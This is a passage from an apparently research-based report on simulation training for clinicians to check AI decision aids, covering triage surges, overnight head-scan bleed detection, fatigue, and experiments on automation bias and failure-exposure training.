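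The eleventh patient, at minute 25, is a 24-year-old with a sprained wrist. A loose finger probe gave an oxygen reading of 82%, so the AI rates her level 2 instead of level 5. Refitting the probe gives 99%. If nobody corrects the error, she gets the last monitored bed, which the man with the heart attack needs. Undertriage is usually more dangerous than overtriage because it can falsely reassure people and delay their care, as *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) notes of triage tools for patients. In a surge, however, overtriage can delay care for other patients.

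A full check, in which the nurse reassesses the patient from the beginning, takes three minutes. This is realistic but quick, since *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* gives three to five minutes for triage. Twelve full checks would take 36 minutes, longer than the surge itself. A targeted check takes 45 seconds. The nurse looks at the patient and repeats the one measurement, or asks the one question, most likely to prove the level wrong. Twelve targeted checks take nine minutes.

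If her other duties leave only four and a half minutes for checking, she has time for six targeted checks. She can choose which levels to check by multiplying the chance that each is wrong by the harm that error would cause, rated from 0 to 100.

| Patients | Chance the level is wrong | Harm if wrong | Expected harm per patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 older or diabetic patients with vague symptoms, rated level 4 | 15% | 90 | 13.5 |
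| 1 patient rated level 2 because of a single odd reading | 40% | 20 | 8 |
| 3 patients rated level 3 | 10% | 40 | 4 |
| 4 patients with minor injuries and normal vital signs | 2% | 50 | 1 |
| 2 obviously very sick patients, already with a doctor | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |

The total expected harm for all twelve patients is 52. Checking the six patients in the top three rows covers 47 of this, or about 90%, while checking six at random would cover half on average. Both planted errors are in the top two rows.

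The table also shows why short checks make sense here. What a check achieves per minute is

expected harm × share of errors the check catches / minutes it takes

If a full check takes three minutes and catches 90% of errors, and a targeted check takes 45 seconds and catches 70%, the targeted check prevents about three times as much harm per minute. When time is limited, a check that takes a quarter as long is the better choice if it catches more than a quarter of the errors a full check would. However, a patient whose diagnosis depends on several facts together might need the full check.

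A nurse with a queue in front of her won't do this arithmetic, and patients don't arrive in order of risk, so she needs a rule simple enough to apply as each one appears, such as "check anyone rated low who is old, diabetic or vague, and anyone rated high on one number". The hospital should base the rule on a review of its own tool's mistakes. It should also expect the rule to miss some mistakes, because the four patients with minor injuries go unchecked. In some runs, the instructor should put the error among those four, so that staff learn to look again at waiting patients once the queue shortens.

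In a surge scenario, instructors should calculate the verification score only for the six patients most worth checking. Averaging it over all twelve would penalise a nurse for sensibly skipping the safest ones.

### The same cases at low and high load

A nurse who misses the heart attack may have been under too much pressure, or the case may have been hard. To tell which, an instructor can run the same cases at low load, with the twelve patients arriving over 90 minutes and someone else answering the phone. Some nurses should also work without the AI's triage levels at each load, because pressure makes triage harder even without AI. The invented results below show the share of nurses who rate the man with the heart attack correctly.

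| | Low load | High load | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI level | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| AI level too low | 75% | 45% | 30 points |

Pressure alone lowers triage performance by 10 points. When the AI suggests the wrong triage level, the drop is 30 points, so the AI's error does 20 points more damage under pressure than without it. If both rows had fallen by 10 points, the surge would have made triage harder without making overreliance worse, and staff would need help with their workload more than practice in checking AI.

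If each nurse works at both loads, the instructor needs two sets of patients of similar difficulty, so that no nurse meets the same patient twice, and should swap which set goes with which load. With four separate groups, it would take nearly 150 nurses in each to detect that 20-point difference reliably, and a study that size suits a network of hospitals. A single department can still run both versions for teaching and let nurses see how their own checking changed.

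### Taking the AI away mid-surge

Hospitals may lose an AI system during a surge because the network fails or because someone decides to switch it off, as in Michigan. This is worth practising in a separate run, although people generally cope better with an absent aid than with a wrong one. After the sixth arrival, the operator replaces the AI levels with a message that the system is unavailable. Participants have the hospital's usual paper triage form and must decide who will assess new arrivals and who will look after the people already waiting.

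A team's response should depend on why it lost the tool. After a network failure, the six triage levels already given are as reliable as before. If the hospital withdrew the tool because it was misjudging patients, those levels are suspect, and someone should recheck the low ones first. An instructor can tell half the teams that the network failed and the other half that the hospital withdrew the tool, then see whether the two groups treat the waiting patients differently.

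A frozen screen is harder to deal with than a blank one. The old triage levels still look current while a patient rated level 4 twenty minutes ago gets worse. The instructor needs to include a clue, such as a stopped clock on the display. When the system comes back, participants also have to notice that it has no data on patients who arrived during the outage.

### How much pressure is useful

This training needs pressure because staff have to learn to choose what to check when they can't check everything, but too much pressure defeats the purpose. According to AHRQ, cognitive overload makes people's decisions less flexible and can lead them to fall back on default thinking. For a nurse with AI levels on her screen, the default is to accept them. If she accepts all twelve because she can't keep up, she has practised the habit the session was meant to change.

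A sensible order is to teach the targeted check on two or three patients with no time limit, then add arrivals, and finally add phone calls and interruptions. The load is about right when participants miss some checks but can still explain which patients they chose to check and why. If they stop talking to each other or can't remember afterwards who was in the waiting room, the instructor should restart the scenario with fewer patients.

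Instructors can also use the session to test ways to reduce the pressure. In the chemotherapy simulation, a set of measures including no-interruption zones significantly reduced pump-programming errors. A triage team could try a similar rule under which nobody speaks to the nurse during a 45-second check unless a patient is in immediate danger.

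## Night-shift supervision scenarios

At night, junior doctors make many decisions alone that they would share with a senior colleague by day. The senior is often at home, reachable by phone or video, and a specialist may not read a scan until morning. If the hospital has software that looks for bleeding on head scans, its result may be the junior's only second opinion on the scan until then. Night scenarios test whether the junior checks that result and calls for help, and whether the senior can spot a mistake from a description over the phone.

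### Scans read overnight

*Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents* describes how trainee radiologists in many teaching hospitals read urgent scans overnight and seniors review their reports the next morning. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two readings for 993 scans from 21 nights in Nottingham, England. Consultants (fully qualified specialists) disagreed with something in 144 of the trainees' reports (14.5%). In 56 cases (5.6%), the disagreement could have changed the patient's treatment, and in 45 of these the trainee had missed a finding.

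Error rates did not clearly rise as the night went on, and senior trainees did about as well as junior ones. But only 11 trainees took part, and the senior ones may have read harder scans. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* reports that 85% of the missed brain bleeds in its sample occurred during on-call shifts. Most emergency head scans also take place during those shifts, so the risk per scan may not be much higher than during the day.

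Software that detects bleeding could reduce missed findings. Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, tested such a tool at a French hospital. Of 164 night-time scans, 21 showed a bleed. The trainees found 18 of these and the AI found 19, including two that the trainees had missed. Mabit and colleagues calculate that trainees and AI together would have found 20 of the 21 bleeds (95.2%).

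No trainee saw the AI's results during those nights, so the 95.2% was calculated rather than observed. It assumes that trainees would have accepted both bleeds that only the AI found, kept the one that only they found, and rejected at least five of the AI's six false alarms. Such trainees would rarely over-rely on the AI and never wrongly dismiss it. Mabit and colleagues suggest that hospitals using the tool might be able to postpone senior review of these scans, but that would be unwise until someone has observed how trainees use it.

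A larger study in Geneva also hid the AI's results from the radiologists. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, analysed 2,153 emergency head scans taken by day and night, 331 of which showed a bleed. Their figures imply the following split.

| | Trainee found the bleed | Trainee missed the bleed |
| --- | --- | --- |
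| AI found the bleed | 272 | 6 |
| AI missed the bleed | 47 | 6 |

As a second opinion, the AI could have caught at most six bleeds that the trainees missed. But the trainees found 47 that the AI missed. If a negative AI result had led them to dismiss more than six of those, or about one in eight, they would have missed more bleeds with the AI than without it. This is a realistic danger, because the breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking experiment caught far fewer of the cancers their AI had missed. The Geneva results may slightly overstate the trainees' accuracy, because the seniors who supplied the correct answers were reviewing the trainees' own reports.

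### Whether juniors are easier to mislead

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 trainee radiologists on 15 written breast-imaging cases that ChatGPT had invented and two radiologists had checked. Each case described the imaging findings and gave an AI estimate of the chance of cancer. The estimate was wrong about half the time. The table shows how often trainees chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a routine follow-up.

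| Trainees | Number | Right estimate | Wrong estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early-stage | 10 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 10 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

When the patient had cancer, early-stage trainees chose correctly 92% of the time if the AI estimate was right and 48% if it was wrong, though each percentage comes from only 25 decisions. The trainees were less confident in the wrong estimates, with a median rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones. A trainee who has similar doubts about an estimate on a night shift has good reason to call someone.

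The result for advanced trainees is probably too reassuring. They read a description of the findings, so they only had to know what those findings meant. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, where radiologists had to interpret the images themselves, even very experienced readers were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. With ten people in each group, a few unusually careful trainees could also have changed the result substantially. Atman and colleagues did not include a condition without AI, so some of the early-stage trainees' errors may reflect the difficulty of the cases.

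Keeping AI away from juniors at night would also have a drawback. They may be the doctors who benefit most from its correct results, even if its wrong results also harm them most. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI.

### The sleep-loss experiment

A laboratory experiment in Berlin found that people checked an automated aid more when they were tired, although one might expect them to check it less. The 32 participants were engineering students, not clinicians, and they supervised a simulated life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within safe limits. When something went wrong, the aid diagnosed the fault. Half the students then made the repair themselves, while for the other half the aid made it once they had confirmed the diagnosis.

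Each student did a day session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and a night session from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, with the aid available in the middle three. The researchers warned the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and told them to check each diagnosis before starting a repair.

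The aid was right every time until the end of the fourth block of the second session, when it gave a wrong diagnosis. The error occurred during the day for 16 students and at night for the other 16.

| | Day | Night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the needed items checked | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Students who followed the first wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

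The first row shows the students' average verification score across the three blocks with the aid. The gap in the last row is large, but the groups were small. If tiredness made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4 times in 100. The records of what students opened make the result more convincing. The seven who followed the wrong diagnosis by day opened an average of 61.5% of the items needed to test it, while the nine who rejected it opened all of them.

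The extra checking slowed students on another task. They had to click an icon whenever it appeared, and at night they became slower at this as the session went on. They remembered to record carbon dioxide levels every minute about as well at night as by day, but rated the night session as more effortful. When the researchers removed the aid for the last block, students who had used the more automated version had much more trouble diagnosing faults at night than by day, while those who had used the simpler aid did not.

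The researchers attribute this to tired people knowing they are impaired and compensating by putting more effort into the task they consider most important, while letting less important tasks slip. They also suggest that sleep loss may make people less willing to take risks, or that checking may have helped the students stay awake.

### Why the extra effort may fail on a ward

The students had one clearly important task, and the researchers had told them it included checking the aid. A junior doctor covering several wards has to decide which task matters most. If she thinks it is seeing the next sick patient, checking the AI becomes one of the lesser tasks that tired people neglect. The same compensating effort could then make overreliance worse.

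The students could also check any item with one click, but a doctor might have to walk to another building to examine a patient. The researchers suspect that tired people check more only when their workload is fairly low, as it was in the experiment.

Night work is often busier than this. *Effects of night-float shifts on cognitive function among radiology residents* (Flink, Hobohm and colleagues, 2024) studied 23 trainees in Cincinnati, who read an average of 6.6 scans an hour on night shifts and 3.1 on day shifts. After night shifts, they reacted more slowly in one test and gave fewer correct answers in a logical reasoning test. They did no worse on the other four tests, which covered memory, visual search and mental flexibility. The reasoning result matters most here because a tired doctor may open the right page and still fail to see that it contradicts the AI.

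Tired doctors also make more mistakes in general. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* describes an earlier randomised trial in which first-year doctors made significantly more serious errors when they worked shifts of 24 hours or more. That trial did not involve AI, and an exhausted doctor could quite possibly check the AI's result more carefully but still write the wrong dose on a prescription.

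Instructors should therefore not assume that fatigue causes overreliance or protects against it. They should record what participants neglect while checking the AI's output, because participants may score well on verification even though nobody went to see one of the patients.

### Trials of closer supervision

Hospitals could address these risks by putting more senior doctors on the ward. Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013) tested this for a year in Philadelphia in *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*. In randomly chosen weeks, an intensive-care specialist worked in the unit from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the other weeks, trainees could telephone the daytime specialists at home.

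Among 1,598 patients, having a specialist in the unit at night made no significant difference to length of stay or deaths. In the unit, 19% of patients died when a specialist was present on their first night, and 18% when one wasn't. Kerlin and colleagues didn't count errors, so the trial can't show whether specialists caught any that would have been missed over the telephone. Even when no specialist was there, trainees had to discuss every new admission and critical event with a more senior doctor within an hour. The trial therefore compared having a specialist present with requiring a conversation, and that requirement is much closer supervision than leaving trainees to decide when to call.

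A nine-month randomised trial on a general medical ward counted errors, but it tested daytime supervision. Senior doctors either joined the juniors' rounds on patients already on the ward or stayed available without joining. Errors were about 15% lower when the seniors joined (91.1 versus 107.6 per 1,000 patient-days), but the difference could be due to chance. First-year doctors also spoke less when a senior was there. A junior who speaks less may be less likely to mention that an AI result seemed odd.

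Neither trial involved AI, and both took place in large teaching hospitals that already had substantial supervision. A hospital shouldn't count on catching more AI errors simply by adding a senior, though the trials don't show that seniors are useless against them. The senior's knowledge of the patient probably matters more, and by telephone that depends on what the junior chooses to report.

### How a senior inherits an error by telephone

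Suppose a junior doctor calls a consultant at home and says first that the AI found no bleeding, then that the scan looks fine to her too, and finally that the patient is rather drowsy. The consultant already believes the scan is clear, so he looks for a harmless reason for the drowsiness and suggests waiting until morning. If she had started with the drowsiness and a newly weak arm, he would probably have thought of a bleed first and then asked how anyone had ruled it out.

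The consultant may also not realise how little evidence he has. "The scan's clear" could mean that a radiologist read it, that the junior looked at it, or that she read out the AI's result. Even if he knows that both the AI and the junior found nothing, he may treat these as independent opinions. In Geneva, the AI missed 16% of bleeds and the trainees missed 3.6%. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have had about two in common among the 331 bleeds, but they had six. The same bleeds were hard for both, although the trainees never saw the AI's result. A junior who looks at a scan after reading "no bleeding detected" is probably even less independent of the AI.

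Sánchez raises the concern that fluent AI text sounds more certain than the output warrants. The studies under review did not test this directly. A junior who reads the text aloud to a consultant may sound equally certain. She may then write "discussed with consultant" in the notes, so the day team sees what looks like agreement between two doctors and an AI, all based on a single AI result.

Juniors can make this less likely by reporting their examination findings first, then their concerns, then who has looked at the scan, and the AI result last. Seniors can ask, "What would you think if we didn't have the AI?" A simulation could test whether the order of the report matters as much as this reasoning suggests. An actor playing the junior would call each senior with the same facts, starting with the AI result for half of them and the examination findings for the other half. Detecting a rise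 from 60% to 80% in requests for an urgent specialist reading would again take about 82 seniors per group.

### A worked scenario: the 4 a.m. head scan

In this illustrative scenario, Mr K is 78 and has been in hospital for two days with a chest infection. He takes the anticoagulant apixaban and fell at home ten days ago. At 3.40 a.m. a nurse tells the junior doctor that Mr K has become drowsy. A head scan is already under way, and at 4 a.m. the AI result is "no bleeding detected". A radiologist will read the scan at 8 a.m. unless someone asks for an urgent reading.

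The AI has missed a left-sided subdural haematoma, a collection of blood between the brain and the skull. After a week or so, this blood looks about as grey on a scan as the brain beside it, so it is easy to overlook. Pedrini and colleagues' software found two of four subdural haematomas of roughly this age and two of eight older ones. It missed more of the fresh, thin ones, 2 to 5 mm thick, but a bleed that small would explain Mr K's symptoms less convincingly.

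| Cue | How the junior can find it | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| His score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, where 15 means fully awake, has fallen from 15 to 13 | Examine him and compare the score with the 10 p.m. chart | An infection could cause this, but so could a bleed |
| His right arm drifts downwards | Ask him to hold out both arms | An infection would not usually weaken one arm |
| He fell recently and takes apixaban | Read the admission note and drug chart | Both make a slow bleed more likely |
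| The left side of the brain looks squashed and pushed towards the right | Open the scan images | This is a sign of the missed bleed itself |

A ward doctor may not recognise the last sign. She gets credit for opening the images even if she can't interpret them, because doing so may lead her to ask someone who can.

In this scenario, the junior must call the senior within ten minutes if the patient's Glasgow Coma Scale score falls by two points or the patient develops new weakness in a limb, whatever the AI result is. If the hospital has its own escalation rule, the instructor should use that instead.

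A negative AI result should not cancel the call. Suppose Mr K's symptoms and history give him a 30% chance of a bleed before the scan. If the AI is as accurate as the one in Geneva, a negative result lowers this to about 7%:

0.30 × 0.16 / (0.30 × 0.16 + 0.70 × 0.944) ≈ 0.07

Here 0.16 is the share of bleeds the AI misses, and 0.944 is the share of scans without a bleed that it correctly reports as clear. If leaving a bleed untreated until morning is 50 times as bad as waking a senior for nothing, the call is worth making whenever the chance of a bleed is above about 2%. A junior can't do this calculation at 4 a.m., so the threshold depends only on things she can see at the bedside. The Imperial doctors readily asked for senior help, but they only had to answer a question on the spot, whereas a junior who has to wake someone may hesitate.

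The senior sits in another room with a telephone and a laptop that can open the record and images. He knows nothing about Mr K until the junior calls. If nobody has acted by 4.50 a.m., Mr K's score falls to 10 and his left pupil widens, which signals dangerous pressure on the brain.

| | Junior | Senior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification score | Share of the four cues she looked for before deciding what to do | Share of the same four cues he knew about before giving advice |
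| Communication | Whether she gave the examination before the AI result, and whether she said who had read the scan | Which cues he asked about or looked up himself |
| Timing | Minutes from reaching the bedside to calling | Minutes from the call to requesting an urgent reading |
| Decision | Called or waited | Requested an urgent reading or accepted the AI result |

Suppose the junior examines Mr K, tests his arms and reads the admission note and drug chart, but doesn't open the images. She scores 0.75 and calls within eight minutes. On the phone, she begins with the AI result and mentions the drowsiness, the fall and the apixaban, but forgets the weak arm. The senior asks no questions, so he knows two of the four cues and scores 0.50. He tells her to examine Mr K again in an hour.

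The junior checked well and called in time, so the instructor does not need to tell her to check more carefully, even though the patient got worse in her care. She needs practice in reporting what she found, and the senior needs practice in asking for it.

For comparison, some pairs should treat the same patient without an AI result. Others should get either a false alarm or a correct negative result for a patient who is drowsy from a painkiller. The Geneva software wrongly flagged 101 scans, most often because of thickened membranes around the brain.

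### Simulating at night or by day

Much of this scenario's difficulty comes from staffing, which instructors can reproduce at 2 p.m. by making the senior available only by telephone, delaying the specialist reading and giving the junior other patients to look after. Daytime sessions are the sensible choice for most staff. A session at 4 a.m. takes doctors away from real patients when few others are available, and a session after a night shift keeps tired people from going home.

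Checking the AI is not necessarily easier in daytime sessions. In the Berlin experiment, rested students followed the wrong diagnosis more often than tired ones. But a daytime session would not show how much tired doctors neglect their other work, or how badly they cope when the AI becomes unavailable.

Several hospitals could jointly test whether tired doctors still check more when they are busy, by running the scenario with rested and tired doctors and giving half of each many more competing tasks. If tired doctors keep up the extra effort under a heavy workload, their verification scores should be at least as high as rested doctors' scores in both conditions. If they don't, their scores should be lower only when they are busy. Detecting a 0.2-point change in the gap between tired and rested doctors' scores would take about 50 people in each of the four groups, assuming scores vary as much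 as in the earlier sample-size example.

A single hospital is better off using a few short night sessions to practise working when the AI becomes unavailable. The simulation operator could turn off the bleed-detection software at 5 a.m., after a junior doctor has used it for several patients, and see whether she still examines the next patient properly and asks for a specialist reading. Other staff must cover her real patients during the exercise, and it should end early enough for her to rest before travelling home.

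## Whether training changes how people check AI output

The most direct evidence that training can change how people check automated aids comes from students supervising simulated machines, not from clinicians. Several experiments compared two ways of preparing people for an aid that would later make a mistake. One group heard that the aid could fail and then practised with it while it worked properly. The other group heard the same warning but also experienced a failure themselves, known as failure exposure. Hospitals have a similar choice between a warning, which takes a minute at an induction talk, and a simulated case with a planted error, which takes staff away from patients for much longer.

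### How little a warning does

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system like the one in the sleep-loss experiment. Fourteen diagnosed every fault unaided. The other 42 had an automated aid. The researchers told them that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and the next one incorrectly.

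Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without it, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the fault wasn't especially hard to identify. While the aid was working, the students who had it still opened about 93% of the readings they needed. But 11 of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to expose it. Students who made the mistake spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right, whereas those who caught the error spent longer on each one.

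Students also checked less thoroughly when a check took more effort. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for diagnoses they could test by opening two readings, but 91.1% for the hardest diagnoses, which also required them to adjust the system and watch how it responded. Those with the most automated version of the aid often skipped the adjustments. A doctor might similarly open the drug chart but not walk to another ward to examine the patient. Simulated cases should therefore include some errors that doctors can't find with one click.

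A low opinion of the aid does not protect people either. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did flying tasks on a computer. Half had an aid that told them when to respond to an event. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always accurate. The aid's instructions were correct 94% of the time, though the students later guessed about 82%. They still followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. They also missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed an average of 0.2 of the same events.

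All the students who used an aid in these two experiments heard a warning, so they might have done even worse without one. A hospital that relies on a warning alone can still expect a large share of its staff to follow the first convincing error they see.

### Explaining automation bias

Skitka's next experiment tested whether a fuller explanation would help. 144 students did the flying tasks, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. Some heard that they could check the aid's instructions against the other instruments, and others that they had to. A third group also heard that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them.

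| What the students heard | Average number of wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
| --- | --- |
| They could check | 3.84 |
| They must check | 3.31 |
| They must check, and why people fail to | 2.59 |

The fuller briefing reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the mildest instruction. This is a useful gain from a few minutes of talk, but the briefed students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Skitka reports that they also did significantly better than students told only that they must check. However, chance could explain this smaller gap, judging by the reported averages and spreads and assuming the three groups were about equal in size. Skitka reports only the two kinds of error, so it is unclear whether the briefing also led students to ignore more of the aid's correct instructions.

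None of the three instructions changed how many unannounced events the students missed. One possible reason is that a wrong instruction from the aid at least gives people a cue to check. To catch an event the aid doesn't announce, they have to keep watching the instruments while doing everything else, and knowing about omission errors doesn't give them more time. The same could apply to a nurse who has learned that the sepsis software misses patients but has eight patients to look after.

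Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, but it had no effect on either kind of error. This isn't surprising, because a label on every instruction doesn't show which one is wrong. Many hospitals print a similar reminder on AI-written notes. The trial of on-screen reliability ratings had better results with a signal that varied from one recommendation to the next.

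### Whether a second person helps

In each pair, one student controlled the simulated aircraft and responded to events, while the other helped watch the instruments. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as students working alone.

Two people could in theory have done much better. Across the whole experiment, students followed 54% of the wrong instructions. If the students in a pair had checked independently, and either could have stopped a mistake, both would have missed only about 29% of the mistakes (0.54 × 0.54). The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size, so either the students in a pair didn't check independently, or one of them noticed errors without managing to stop them.

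One reason may be that the helper was also working on a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Another may be social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. A related simulation with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

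These results leave open whether a second checker can help, because both students watched the same display and neither had a separate item to check. In a handoff, an instructor could make the sender responsible for comparing the drug chart with the AI summary and the receiver responsible for the results page, so that neither could assume the other had already looked. This arrangement is plausible but untested, and should be compared with ordinary shared responsibility before a hospital relies on it.

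### Practice with wrong diagnoses

Bahner and colleagues describe the Berlin laboratory's early test of failure exposure. During training, the aid misdiagnosed some faults for one group, while the other group was only told that failures might occur. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Manzey and colleagues report that about 21% of the participants in an experiment of this kind later followed a wrong diagnosis. That is only five of 24 people, so the experiment gives better evidence about checking than about mistakes.

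*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports a larger test with 88 engineering students. Each student first spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test on another day. All were then told that the aid was reliable but not perfect and that they should always check it. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. Everyone then saw either 5 correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final wrong diagnosis.

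| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Overall, experiencing one earlier failure prevented about one mistake for every six people. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one in three to one in 40. The researchers' significance test gives a probability of less than 3 in 100 that chance alone would produce a gap this large. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 5 in 100. The result is encouraging, but it could have changed if a few students had acted differently.

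Most of the benefit was in the half-hour groups. After two hours, the students who had encountered a failure made only one fewer mistake than those who had not. The groups are too small to show that the protection wears off, and the researchers found no significant effect from the number of correct diagnoses. But hospitals want the benefit of training to last for months, and the evidence for any benefit after even two hours is weak.

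In the two-hour groups, students who had encountered a failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the difference did not shrink over the session. The extra checking took no measurable extra time. However, these groups' mistakes differed by only one. Checking was already nearly complete, so a small increase may not prevent many mistakes. Ward staff who check much less have more room to improve.

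The students' trust in the AI fell sharply after the first failure, then recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking just as carefully. A hospital that surveyed staff a few weeks after training might therefore find their trust back at its old level and wrongly conclude that the training had worn off.

Reichenbach and colleagues also stopped the simulation right after the final wrong diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had followed it, six had not opened all the evidence. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly recall what it showed. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was actually much lower. Only one student remembered all the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

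The students answered after deciding, so some may have seen the correct value and then misremembered it to fit what they had done. Forgetting seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could not recall everything they had checked. Across Manzey and colleagues' two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence against it.

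Training that only increased the number of pages people open would not have helped those 16. An instructor could ask participants to say what they expect to find if the AI is right, then read out the actual value. A doctor checking a dose might say, "For this to be right, her kidney function should be normal," before opening the result. She would then have to compare the result with her prediction, rather than glance at a page she assumes will be fine. None of these experiments tested this method, but it addresses the mistake many of the students made.

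### Practice with missed alarms

Bahner and colleagues then gave students practice with missed alarms, which reduced omission errors but not commission errors. During three 20-minute training periods, the aid missed two of ten faults for one group and none for the other, although both groups heard that it could fail. The students recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each period how well they had done, so anyone who overlooked a missed alarm found out.

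The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, got the next two right, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Missed alarms in training | Warning only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlooked the first new missed alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second new missed alarm | 18% | 22% |

The percentages for the first new missed alarm appear to represent 2 of 11 students in one group and 8 of 10 in the other. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. The trained students also watched the system more closely while it seemed normal, requesting about 19 pieces of information a minute compared with 14 in the other group.

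The gap had almost disappeared by the next missed alarm. The untrained students had improved, evidently because they had now experienced a missed alarm themselves, while the trained students had not become worse. People can learn this lesson from their first failure wherever it happens, but in a simulation no patient is harmed. An instructor who evaluated the course using only the later missed alarm would have concluded that the training did nothing.

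The aid gave the wrong diagnosis on the last fault, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. By then, the aid had missed at least two alarms for every student, most recently on the previous fault. These misses did not lead most students to check the diagnosis adequately. On the first nine faults, both groups had looked at an average of about 60% of the readings they needed to test a diagnosis.

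The groups were small, but two other findings support separate practice for missed alarms and wrong diagnoses. Students who made one kind of mistake were no more likely to make the other. In the earlier experiment with wrong diagnoses, training made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them monitor the system more while it seemed normal. Practice with each kind of failure improved the checking needed to catch it, but did not seem to improve checking for the other kind.

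It may be quite reasonable to distrust only the function that failed. If a smoke detector fails to go off, that is a good reason to doubt the detector, but not necessarily the thermostat made by the same company. Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable for people to judge each function separately, but they acknowledge that in an older experiment, distrust of one function spread to others. Such spread would make training easier, but it could also lead staff to reject a function that works well.

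It is safer for a hospital to assume that staff need to practise with each kind of failure that matters. With an AI scribe, that probably means practising finding a drug the summary leaves out as well as correcting one it gets wrong. Nobody in these experiments switched to a different aid, so the results can't show whether a nurse who has practised with sepsis software would also check an AI-written handoff more carefully.

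### The claim that training cannot prevent automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is true if "prevented" means eliminated. Students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions after Skitka's full briefing, and two of the students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis followed another one.

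The review's broad statement about prevention is a poor summary if it means that training has no effect. The briefing reduced commission errors, practice with missed alarms reduced omission errors, and people made fewer mistakes with a wrong diagnosis after encountering an earlier one. Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the review and worked on all the Berlin experiments, later recommended with his colleagues that training designers consider including practical experience with failures. The review therefore shouldn't discourage a hospital from trying failure exposure.

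The review also found that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, which is easier to reconcile with the experiments. The warned groups in Berlin practised with the aid, sometimes for as long as the exposed groups, but it worked correctly throughout their practice. Hospital staff get roughly the same kind of practice when they are introduced to a new AI tool by clicking through a few successful examples. They learn how to use the tool and gain some reason to believe it, but they don't practise catching its mistakes. The experiments suggest that such practice becomes useful when it includes failures.

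### Evidence from clinicians

The trial in which 44 AI-trained physicians scored 11.6 percentage points lower with flawed chatbot suggestions had no untrained group, so it can't show whether their 20-hour course worked. If untrained physicians would have lost 20 points, the course prevented about two-fifths of the drop, but if they would also have lost 11.6 points, it made no difference. The course could even have made physicians more vulnerable, because spending 20 hours learning to use chatbots might make someone readier to accept their suggestions. Hospitals should therefore be sceptical of any claim that completing an AI course makes staff safe.

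The exercise in which second-year medical students ranked diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot has a similar limitation. The students heard the lecture on AI before making either list, so comparing the lists doesn't show whether the lecture helped them resist a wrong suggestion.

The simulations in Los Angeles and at Imperial exposed trainees and doctors to AI errors but did not test whether the experience changed how they later checked AI output. Apparently, no published trial in medicine, nursing, pharmacy or radiology has given some staff simulated cases with AI errors and a comparison group none, then counted how many errors each group missed in new cases.

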